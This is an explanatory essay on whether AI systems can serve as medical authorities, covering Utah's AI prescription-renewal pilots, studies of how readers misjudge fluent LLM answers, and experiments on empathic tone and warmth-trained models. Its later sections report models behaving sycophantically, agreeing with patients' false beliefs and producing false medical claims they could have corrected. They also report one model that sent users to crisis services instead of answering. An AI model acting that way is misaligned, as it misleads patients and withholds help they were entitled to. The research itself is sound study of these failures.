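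Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that doctors were originally to review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, after which the software would renew prescriptions in that class on its own. Early reports therefore described the pilot as AI prescribing without physicians. But AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every renewal in July 2026, and that the company expected to move to full automation soon. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that in October a doctor still had to approve each renewal before it reached the pharmacy. Eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board had asked the state to halt the pilot in March, but it declined.

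In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to a doctor. Origo reports that the doctors considered 69% of these referrals justified and the rest too cautious. So of every 100 requests, the software would have renewed between six and seven that a doctor would not have renewed as they stood, and it referred about nine unnecessarily. Overall, it matched the doctors about 85% of the time. A rule that approved every request would have matched them about 74% of the time, assuming that the doctors would have renewed wherever they found the software too cautious.

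The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports, and the state has begun an independent review. About three months into the pilot, the state regulator had heard of no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements it reported as minor-to-moderate risk at most, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. These results are reassuring about the supervised service, but they don't show how safe the software would be alone, because the doctors could stop any renewal they disagreed with.

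In October 2026 Utah also let a company called Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne, from a list of eight creams and gels. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), doctors review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out and for the next 400 afterwards, then check a monthly sample of at least 10%. Before each reduction in oversight, the software's decisions must match the reviewing doctors' in at least 95% of cases, and it must not miss any "hard stop", a reason that the patient should not have the drug. Doctronic's 91% would fall short of the 95% requirement.

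The second condition is less strict than it sounds. If the software misses no hard stop in 100 patients, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3% of patients (at the usual 95% confidence level). If only ten of those patients had a reason to be refused, the software could be missing up to about a quarter of such reasons. Acne creams rarely do serious harm, so this may be acceptable for Nolla, but the same results would not be good grounds for automating decisions about a riskier drug.

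A permit to act alone is weak evidence of epistemic authority. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) describes each agreement as a controlled test of whether the service is safe. The state grants the permit partly to collect that evidence, so the permit itself doesn't prove that the service is safe.

### A clinician and an AI as one expert

Ferrario and colleagues propose that the clinician and the system can hold authority together. They argue that a person who successfully makes an AI system part of her way of working forms a hybrid agent with it, and that this hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. In their view, the question of whether to trust AI should be about this hybrid.

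The pair's reliability depends on how successfully the clinician resolves disagreements with the AI. In the earlier example with independent errors, both are right in 72% of cases and both are wrong in 2%. If the clinician always picks the right answer when they disagree, the pair will be right 98% of the time. If she always picks the wrong one, it will be right only 72% of the time, compared with 90% for the AI alone. Putting a clinician in charge of an AI can therefore produce a less reliable source than the AI alone. Goh and colleagues found something close to this. Physicians with access to an LLM did hardly better than physicians without one, even though the LLM did well by itself.

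One way to combine the two is the "peer model" described in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*. The clinician and the algorithm each give a probability for every possible diagnosis, and the model adds the two sets and rescales them. If the doctor thinks there is a 30% chance that lisinopril is the cause and the AI puts it at 80%, the combined figure is 55%. This is simple, but it gives both sources equal weight even if one is usually more accurate. It also ignores differences in the evidence behind each figure, such as a nurse's note that only the doctor took into account.

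A better rule is for the clinician to follow the AI on questions where it has been shown to do better than her, unless she can point to relevant information it lacked. Suppose she has such information in one case in ten, and in those cases she is right 95% of the time and the AI 60%. If the AI is right 90% of the time overall, using her answer in those cases and the AI's in the rest raises accuracy to 93.5%. The rule also clarifies the intermediate view that she owes a reason for departing from the AI's output, because it specifies what counts as a good reason. For example, she could depart from the output because the prompt left out last week's phone call, but not merely because she would have worded it differently.

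Some philosophers would restrict AI more tightly. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, would allow opaque systems only for patients in dire straits or when the physician can confirm the result independently, as a writer can with a spellchecker, because physicians owe patients an explanation even when the AI is reliable. But if physicians follow an AI only where they can confirm its answer, they lose most of its benefit on questions where it is better than they are.

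Treating AI as an authority also carries a risk. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers on the Use*, an interview study of clinicians about AI for detecting melanoma, points out that once people think of AI as an "expert guide", ignoring it becomes hard to justify, and clinicians may feel less accountable for the decision. Working with the AI can then turn into simply obeying it, although the clinician still has the final say.

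### From a test question to a conversation

All of these calculations assume that somebody has already chosen the question. The AI's 90% is its accuracy on that question, with certain information, for patients like those in the test. A portal message rarely comes with the question settled and the information supplied. The man with the cough asked whether to stop his tablets, but before anyone can answer, someone has to decide whether the main issue is the drug, an infection or his lack of sleep, and what else to ask him. A system could be excellent at naming the cause of a cough from a full description and still fail to ask whether he has had a cold. In a study of members of the public who used chatbots to work through medical scenarios, the models did far better alone than the people did with their help.

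Even a routine renewal can depend on how the patient understands a question. Suppose Doctronic's software asks the man whether lisinopril has given him any side effects. He thinks his cough is left over from a cold, so he says no, and the software renews the drug. The renewal fits his answer but may be wrong for him. A doctor rushing through renewals might make the same mistake. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record, and compares this with the information clinicians usually have when they renew prescriptions. The comparison is fair because human practice is the realistic alternative. However, a health record won't include a cough that the patient never mentioned.

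Sometimes the goal of treatment is also unsettled. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* notes that most algorithms recommend the treatment that best prolongs life, while a patient may prefer the one that causes the least pain. Even if such an algorithm predicted survival perfectly, it could recommend the wrong treatment for that patient.

Bjerring and Busch accept this limit themselves. After arguing for a duty to defer, they argue that following an opaque system conflicts with patient-centred medicine, in which doctor and patient share information and deliberate together. They leave the conflict unresolved. Funer suggests sorting decisions by how much insight they require. On this view, reliability is often enough, but for some decisions, and perhaps most, patients also need reasons they can follow and question.

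Regulators have mostly dealt with the problem by limiting in advance which questions the software can answer. Nolla's patients have to be adults with mild or moderate acne, and the software chooses from a short list of skin treatments. Within these limits, a good enough record could justify deferring to it. Its authority would not extend to a patient who asks about her acne and mentions that she has also been feeling very low.

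An AI system may be an authority on only part of a reply it drafts to a patient. If it has done well in tests on drug side effects, it could be a better authority than the doctor on how often lisinopril causes a cough and how soon the cough should clear after a patient stops taking the drug. Unless the doctor has relevant information that the system lacked, she has good reason to accept its figures over her own memory. Relying on its advice about whether a particular patient should stop taking lisinopril requires separate evidence, from tests in which the system has to find out what is wrong and what matters to the patient before it answers.

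## Whether fluent text makes readers too confident

Tests can show which questions an AI system answers well, but few people who read its answers have seen the results. The man with the cough has only the paragraph on his screen. His doctor knows more medicine, but she too has to judge the draft largely by reading it. Neither would need the test results if the wording of an answer showed how accurate it was.

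### Fluency as a sign of knowledge

When a person writes a clear, detailed answer, it is some evidence that they know the subject. Someone who can explain how lisinopril affects bradykinin, and how soon the cough it can cause should stop after the patient quits the drug, has probably studied it, because the explanation is hard to invent. An LLM writes just as fluently when its answer is wrong.

Suppose people who know the answer to a medical question write a clear, detailed reply 80% of the time, and people who are guessing do so 20% of the time. A reader who starts at 50% confidence that the writer knows the answer should rise to 80% after such a reply. If an LLM writes such a reply 99% of the time in both cases, she should stay at 50%. If she judges the LLM's reply as she would a person's, she will be 30 percentage points too confident.

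*Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* explains that online health information is often fragmented and inconsistent, whereas a chatbot combines it into one coherent answer. This makes the information easier to use, but the patient may not learn when a matter is unsettled, as he would from finding three websites that disagree.

### Two gaps between the model and its readers

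When an LLM answers a multiple-choice question, it gives each option a probability, and these probabilities carry some information about its uncertainty. Researchers treat the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence, but readers usually don't see it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can infer the model's confidence from the text of its answers.

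Researchers recruited 301 US adults online and showed each of them 40 questions with an LLM's answers. Some participants saw multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct. In the first experiment, 122 participants read the LLM's default explanations. In the second, 179 read explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded.

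The study compares readers with the model in two ways. The calibration gap is the difference between the readers' calibration error and the model's. To calculate this error, researchers group the answers by confidence, measure how far each group's average confidence is from its share of correct answers, and average these distances, giving larger groups more weight. The discrimination gap is the model's score minus the readers' on a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The score is the chance that confidence is higher in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so perfect discrimination scores 100% and random guessing scores 50%.

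Suppose an LLM answers ten questions and gets six right:

| Confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: 80% | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Model: 40% | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| Reader: 90% | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| Reader: 70% | 3 | 2 | 60% |

The model's calibration error is zero because its confidence matches the share of right answers in both groups. The reader is 30 points too confident about five answers and 10 points too confident about the other five, so her average error is 20 points. The calibration gap is therefore also 20 points.

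A right answer can be paired with a wrong one in 24 ways. The model's confidence is higher for the right answer in 12 of these pairs, equal in 10 and lower in 2. If ties count as half, the model scores 17 out of 24, or 71%. The reader scores 12 out of 24, or 50%, so the discrimination gap is 21 percentage points.

The two gaps need different remedies. If the reader knew that this model is right 60% of the time, she could assign 60% confidence to every answer and her calibration error would fall to zero, but she still wouldn't know which four answers were wrong.

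The participants in the study had much the same difficulty:

| Model | Calibration error: model | Readers, default text | Readers, matched wording | Discrimination: model | Readers, default text | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10 points | 26 | 15 | 75% | 59% | 69% |
| PaLM 2 | 15 points | 29 | 23 | 75% | 60% | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14 points | 17 | 11 | 78% | 59% | 69% |

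With the default explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The calibration gap was large for the two older models but only about 2 points for GPT-4o mini. The size of this gap also depends on the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions so that the model's confidence was spread evenly, which left more hard questions than usual. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a large trivia sample right but only 63% of the selected questions, so a participant who expected its usual performance would have looked overconfident. The discrimination gap is the more robust finding, because a general impression of a model's accuracy does not help readers identify its mistakes.

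Longer explanations made readers more confident in the answers but no better at judging them. Readers trusted long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) more than short ones (typically 24 to 34 words), and short ones more than an answer with no explanation. But their discrimination score was 54% with long explanations and 57% with no explanation. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did not score significantly better.

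Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the prose fails to convey the model's uncertainty. First, developers train LLMs on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to prefer detailed explanations. Second, an LLM writes one word at a time, so once it has given an answer, the most likely continuation may be text that supports it. The experiments did not test either idea.

Some explanations began with "I am not sure", some with "I am somewhat sure" and others with "I am sure", and readers' confidence closely followed these phrases. For the "matched wording" columns, the researchers kept only the ratings in which the phrase suited the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, that meant "not sure" up to 65% and "sure" above 75%. Among these ratings, both gaps were narrower for all three models.

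This was a simulation, however, since nobody in the study used a system that always hedged accurately. The researchers also chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data, which inflates the result. For GPT-3.5, the discrimination score was 69% with the chosen cut-offs and averaged 65% across all the cut-offs they tried, which was still better than with default text.

Well-placed doubt did not help participants answer the questions themselves. In the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the LLM's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the LLM was right on 39% of those questions. A patient who doubts an answer about his tablets can ask a doctor, which these participants could not do.

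### Wrong answers about health

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) used 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a website where doctors reply. GPT-3, a model from 2020, wrote an alternative answer to each question. Four physicians rated the AI's answers, and the researchers used those ratings to class 56% of the answers as high in accuracy and 44% as low.

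The study had 300 participants in three experiments, and each person read ten answers. In the first experiment, they guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and felt about as sure of their wrong guesses as of their right ones.

In the second, participants judged the answers without knowing who had written them. They called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. They also imagined being the patient and rated how likely they would be to follow the advice. The averages were 4.00 out of 5 for high-accuracy AI answers, 3.85 for low-accuracy ones and 3.68 for doctors' answers. These differences could easily be due to chance, so participants were about as willing to follow an answer that physicians had doubts about as one that physicians approved of.

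Length cannot explain this, because all three kinds of answer averaged 40 to 47 words. But the AI's answers were easier to understand, and some doctors had evidently typed in a hurry. One answer about taping fingers misspells "circulation" and runs several instructions together. Participants may have marked down the doctors' answers for careless writing, which has little to do with whether the advice is sound.

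The study is weaker evidence about dangerous advice. An answer counted as low in accuracy if most of the physicians' verdicts were "maybe" or worse, so many of these answers may have been incomplete rather than harmful. The physicians also seem to have known that an AI had written the answers. When six other physicians rated the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the "low accuracy" answers may have been about as good as a doctor's, in which case participants who would have followed them were less gullible than the title suggests.

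In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked participants to judge whether claims that could be checked against Wikipedia were true, and gave some of them an explanation from GPT-3.5. When the explanation reached the right verdict, participants were correct 87% of the time, against 61% for people with no help. When it reached the wrong verdict, they were correct only 35% of the time, against 49% with no help. People who read Wikipedia passages instead were correct 54% of the time on the claims GPT-3.5 got wrong. Overall, they were about as accurate as those given explanations but took two and a half times as long, a serious drawback for a doctor with a full inbox.

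### When people have to ask the question themselves

In all these experiments, the question was already written. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to work through medical situations as if they were at home. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right response to each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS website.

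Given the full text of a scenario, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. People without an assigned LLM did just as well at choosing a response, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

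Some of the information never reached the model. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out something important, and in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. Doctors learn to draw such details out of patients. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

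The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, 26 points lower than when they were tested alone. The score for participants' final answers was at least another 34 points lower, so over half of the total loss came after a relevant condition had appeared on the screen. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, hardly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. This looks like the same discrimination gap in a more realistic setting.

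The advice was also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the other to seek emergency care. According to Bean and colleagues, a detail such as whether a headache had developed "suddenly" could change the answer dramatically. Neither participant could have known from one confident reply how easily a small change in wording might have changed the advice. When asked to justify a choice, one participant said the AI "seemed pretty confident".

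The trial did not vary the style of the answers, so it can't show how much of the failure fluency caused. It does show that a model's medical knowledge may not reach the person who needs it. When the researchers replaced the participants with an LLM playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the participants did. Companies that test their chatbots only on simulated patients could miss much of the problem.

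### When the reader is a specialist

Clinicians can check fluent text against their own knowledge. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

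| Format | GPT-4's accuracy alone | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% for the first item | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% for the first item |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the AI's reasoning was sound. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning helps radiologists decide when to accept the AI's diagnosis and when to override it. This is plausible if visible reasoning is compared with the ranked list. But radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it 91% of the time if the reasoning was sound and 94% of the time if it was faulty. They may have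 recognised the right diagnosis from the scan, but these figures are little evidence that they checked the reasoning.

Part of the gain may have come from better diagnoses, since GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. The gain remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. That comparison excluded many of the cases where AI could have made a difference. The 30% figure is also uncertain because GPT-4 was wrong on only four of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step.

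The ranked list did the most harm when GPT-4 was wrong. It was only slightly longer than the step-by-step version, so length alone does not explain the difference. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete and discourage doctors from thinking of a sixth. A draft that lists several causes of a cough could mislead in the same way if it omits the right one. Other specialties are probably affected too, since *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both effects among 46 physicians assessing skin conditions.

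GPT-4 alone still did better than any group of radiologists, the specialists who were supposed to check it. That makes it hard to treat these results purely as a warning about AI.

### Better models and stated uncertainty

Most of these experiments used models that are at least two years old. One could object that newer models make fewer mistakes and that developers can train them to indicate uncertainty.

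Greater accuracy can close the calibration gap even if readers' confidence stays the same. If people are always 90% confident and the model improves from 60% to 90% correct, their confidence becomes justified on average, but they still can't tell which tenth of the answers is wrong. Confidence that is justified on average may be good enough for questions about refills or mild side effects, but it is less reassuring when one mistake could kill someone.

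Tests suggest that recent models still make dangerous mistakes. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 gave the highest share of acceptable answers to patients' questions about breathing problems, but all three models tested underrated the urgency of some cases and made major safety errors. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a test in which ChatGPT Health advised care within a day or two, instead of immediate hospital care, for more than half of the emergencies. In borderline cases, its advice also shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when the prompt mentioned relatives who played down the symptoms.

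In psychiatric cases, by contrast, GPT-5 chose the right level of urgency only slightly more often than GPT-4o (45.5% versus 42.0%) in one condition of *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026). Both models recognised all 28 of the most urgent cases, so their mistakes were in the less urgent ones.

Such scores also depend on how researchers ask the questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, two Claude 4.6 models and two Gemini 3 models on 17 new scenarios. The models' combined score was 63.6% in one question format and 70.1% in another. All these studies tested the models without real users, and Bean and colleagues found that such results poorly predict how people will fare. The models in their trial already named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, so more medical knowledge could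 have added only about five percentage points. A newer model would help more by asking better questions and making its main advice harder to miss. Bean and colleagues are unsure whether gains on benchmarks will carry over to real users.

Stated uncertainty is more promising because readers respond to it, though not very precisely. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 84% of the time when it began "I'm pretty confident it's". But they relied on answers beginning "I'm pretty sure it's" only 52% of the time, although few people could say how the last two phrases differ. Under the cut-offs that Steyvers and colleagues used for GPT-3.5, an answer with a 60% chance of being right would begin with "I am not sure". If patients reacted as people did in the other study, they would ignore nearly all such answers,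 even though most would be right.

In medicine, the right action also depends on more than how likely the answer is. A 20% chance of a heart attack is ample reason to call an ambulance, but a chatbot that says "I'm not sure, maybe it's your heart" could keep the patient at home, even though it expresses the doubt fairly. A reply can also contain claims of very different certainty. Lisinopril can certainly cause a cough, but it is doubtful whether it is causing this man's cough, and a hedge at the top of the message would weaken both claims. The draft should attach the doubt to the second claim and say what would settle it, such as whether he has recently had a cold.

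General warnings are less useful than hedges on particular claims. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), warnings about the risks of AI health information lowered people's trust in LLMs but not their confidence in their decisions about whether to rely on an answer. A warning that applies equally to every answer cannot help readers find the wrong ones. Links to sources might help, but research reviewed in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) suggests that citations can raise trust even when they only weakly support the claim.

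### Which position gains, and what would settle it

These findings are a reason not to defer to an AI just because its answer reads well. They do not refute the argument from reliability, which rests on test results. A hospital can obtain those results and use them to decide which kinds of question its software answers well enough. Patients using a chatbot on their own usually can't, so they have no good way to tell whether it is an authority.

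The tool view would put a clinician between the software and the patient. This seems wise when patients cannot judge the text themselves, though the radiologists' results show that expertise protects only partly. On balance, the evidence favours the intermediate view, provided that clinicians base the weight they give an answer on the software's test record and not on how well the answer is written.

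A better experiment would use a current model and real portal questions whose right answers later became clear. Patients and clinicians would read replies to someone else's question, so that nobody acted on bad advice. Some of the replies would be wrong. The researchers would randomly vary whether a reply used the model's default wording, expressed doubt about particular claims, or came with the system's record of accuracy on similar questions. Readers would say how likely each reply was to be right and whether they would follow it, wait or ask a clinician. Another group would question the system themselves, as in the Oxford trial.

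If 90 of 100 replies are right, readers who follow 90% of replies regardless of accuracy will follow nine of the ten wrong ones, while readers who follow 90% of the right replies but only 20% of the wrong ones will follow two. If careful wording meant that patients reading without a clinician followed only two wrong replies, and clinician review did no better, there would be little safety reason to require review for such questions. If patients followed nine despite careful wording and clinicians followed only two, the evidence for the tool view would be much stronger than it is now.

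## Whether a warm tone misleads

AI drafts are often warm as well as fluent. Warmth here means wording that expresses care, reassurance and closeness, whether or not the writer feels anything. A warm draft to the man with the cough might say "I'm so sorry you're losing sleep" before it mentions lisinopril. The sympathy could make him trust the medical advice more than it deserves. Separately, a model built to sound warm could give worse advice. Researchers need texts with the same medical content in different tones to test the first effect, and answers to the same questions from a warm model and an ordinary one to test the second.

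### How readers rate AI's empathy

In 2023, Ayers and colleagues asked licensed clinicians to compare ChatGPT's and physicians' answers to 195 patient questions from an online forum. The clinicians judged 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians', according to the review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*. This result popularized the idea of a kind chatbot, but ChatGPT's answers were also much longer, and doctors may take less care with strangers on a forum than with their own patients.

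Most later studies also found AI replies more empathetic than clinicians' replies. The review *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* covers 15 comparisons from 2023 and 2024, of which 13 favoured AI on empathy and two, both in dermatology, favoured humans. The pooled difference was 0.87 standard deviations, or about two points on a ten-point scale. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average AI reply would score higher than about four in five of the clinicians' replies. All the pooled studies used ChatGPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and assessed text alone, often with raters in place of patients. In one study, 64 patients who did not know the source also rated ChatGPT's answers higher for empathy, at 4.18 out of 5 compared with 2.70 for expert physicians' answers.

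Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, reused the 2023 answers and found that readers also rated ChatGPT's higher for quality and trust. This doesn't show that empathy produced the trust, because the answers differed in content as well as tone.

### Same content, different tone

Few experiments have changed the tone of medical advice while holding its content fixed. In *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses*, Ouyang, Du and colleagues (2026) showed 80 people mock-ups of a medical chatbot that gave the same information with and without empathic wording. The chatbot's picture was a human face, a cartoon person or an abstract icon. Participants trusted the empathic versions more and were more willing to use them. Empathy raised trust most when the picture was a human face.

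Neither a face nor a kind sentence makes medical information more accurate, so something other than the content affected participants' trust. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because if people trust a good system too little, a friendlier tone may bring their trust closer to the right level. The experiment included no wrong advice, so it cannot show whether warmth leads people to follow advice they should reject. Participants also saw every version, which may have made them exaggerate the differences.

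The kind of warmth matters as well. In *Artificial empathy in healthcare chatbots*, Seitz compared chatbots that claimed to share the user's feelings, expressed sympathy, offered practical help in a caring way, or did none of these. All three kinds of empathy made the chatbot seem warmer, which raised trust. But claiming to share feelings or expressing sympathy also made it seem less authentic, which offset part of the gain in trust. Offering help did not have this drawback, nor did expressions of feeling from a human. In an online experiment on health chatbots, Jee Won Kim likewise found that emotional empathy made a chatbot seem less authentic, which in turn made people less inclined to follow its advice. The effect varied with whether the illness carried a stigma.

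Outside medicine, warmth can make a message less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people to decide on a budget for a fictional flood barrier. An AI assistant then gave everyone the same prepared arguments against the experts' recommendation, adding greetings, praise and emojis for some participants. On its own, this warmth made the assistant less persuasive and had no detectable effect on whether people changed their decision. Most of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, whatever the tone. The experiment tested only a crude form of warmth, though, on people who were not ill or frightened.

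People's stated preferences about tone are a poor guide to how they react to it. Huang, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, surveyed 191 parents and other caregivers about answers to questions on children's infections. Before reading any answers, nearly half gave warmth low or very low importance. Yet those who were happier with an answer's warmth were also more satisfied with it overall, even after the researchers accounted for how accurate and useful participants thought it was. Eighteen participants rejected any empathy from AI, and one said it made the information harder to trust. The answers also differed in length and content, so the survey can't isolate the effect of tone.

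Warm wording probably raises trust in a medical chatbot for many readers and lowers it for some. None of these experiments tested both warm and neutral wording with both correct and incorrect medical advice, so they can't show that warmth misleads.

### Training a model to sound warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested more directly whether warmth makes the content worse. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite each of the chatbot's replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then used the rewritten replies to fine-tune (further train) five existing models: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o.

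The researchers checked that the training had worked by measuring how much better a reply fitted after words like "My friend said" than after words like "The stranger said". People also rated the retrained models' replies as warmer.

The researchers then gave the original and warm models the same questions on medicine, general trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. They reworded the medical exam questions to sound like a person asking for help, so that "A 15-year-old boy presents with" became "My brother, a 15-year-old". GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its marks against human judgements.

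The warm models made more mistakes on all four subjects. On the medical questions, their error rate was 8.6 percentage points higher than the originals'. The rise was 7.43 points on average across subjects, and it changed when the user added something personal to the question:

| What the user added | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 points |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 points |
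| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A false belief about the answer | 11 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

The paper's abstract reports a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average rise on any of the four subjects when users added nothing. The averages better reflect the typical effect of warmth.

A false belief was a sentence such as "I think the answer is London" added after a question about the capital of France. Without such a sentence, the warm models already made about seven more errors per hundred questions, so the false belief accounts for only about four of the 11 extra errors. Even so, patients who write in are often both upset and mistaken about their illness, and they would get the worst answers.

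Many standard tests would not detect the problem. The warm models did about as well as the originals in general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b, the smallest, did worse in general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. In the Oxford Internet Institute's 2026 summary, most models reject the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack, while a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response" and entertain the idea. A patient who believed the myth could delay calling an ambulance.

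### Is warmth to blame, or retraining?

Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues retrained three of the larger models on the same conversations, rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These "cold" models did about as well as the originals or better, with changes ranging from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer. They consistently made fewer errors than the warm models. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced their average rise in errors from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

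Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, object that the comparison lacked a model trained on the original, unrewritten replies. They made that comparison with three small models and 15,870 conversations from the same public collection. Training on the original replies lowered the models' scores on medical tasks, and adding warmth lowered them almost no further. On medical exam questions, accuracy fell by 2, 3 and 10 points with the original replies and by 3, 4 and 9 with the warm ones. On open-ended medical reasoning, the losses were 1, 12 and 10 points with the original replies and 2, 14 and 10 with the warm ones.

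The two results conflict less than they seem to. Small models may lose knowledge more easily in any retraining, as Llama-8b did in the Oxford study, and Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations. The cold models were all larger and kept their accuracy, which is hard to explain if retraining alone did the harm. But warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth, since instructions to be "direct and concise" could have taught the cold models to answer the question more directly. Comparing warm, cold and unrewritten replies in a current large model could settle the matter, but nobody has done this yet.

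Hospitals can set the tone of drafts through the prompt, without retraining a model. When Ibrahim and colleagues instructed three models to be warm, accuracy also tended to fall, though the drops were smaller and less consistent than after retraining. When users stated a false belief, the instruction lowered Qwen-32b's accuracy by up to 14 points and Llama-70b's by up to 12. Shi and colleagues found that a similar instruction cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in medical reasoning from 43% to 22%, although it improved the same model's arithmetic. GPT-4o-mini scored best on trivia questions when instructed to be warm about emotional content and direct about facts. A hospital that wants kinder drafts would do better to ask for warmth only in the greeting and the acknowledgement, and to test the result on medical questions.

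Distress in the patient's message can also affect an ordinary model. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to the same questions, and medical reasoning got worse in five of the six models they tested. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes sent the user to a crisis service instead of answering the medical question.

### Agreeing with a patient's mistake

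Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's belief even when it is false, does not require a warm tone. *When helpfulness backfires* tested LLMs with illogical requests for medical information and found that the models produced false information even when they had the knowledge to see the mistake. Such a request might be for a note explaining why Zestril causes less coughing than lisinopril, when Zestril is a brand of lisinopril. The paper expects subtler mistakes to be even harder for the models to resist, and patients usually can't tell when their questions contain one.

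To measure sycophancy, researchers have to separate it from ignorance. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* describes one way to do this. A model diagnoses a case from a neutral prompt, then again from a prompt that suggests a particular wrong answer. If it was right the first time and switches to the suggested answer, the suggestion probably caused the error. Hospitals could test drafting tools the same way, using messages in which patients give their own explanation for a symptom.

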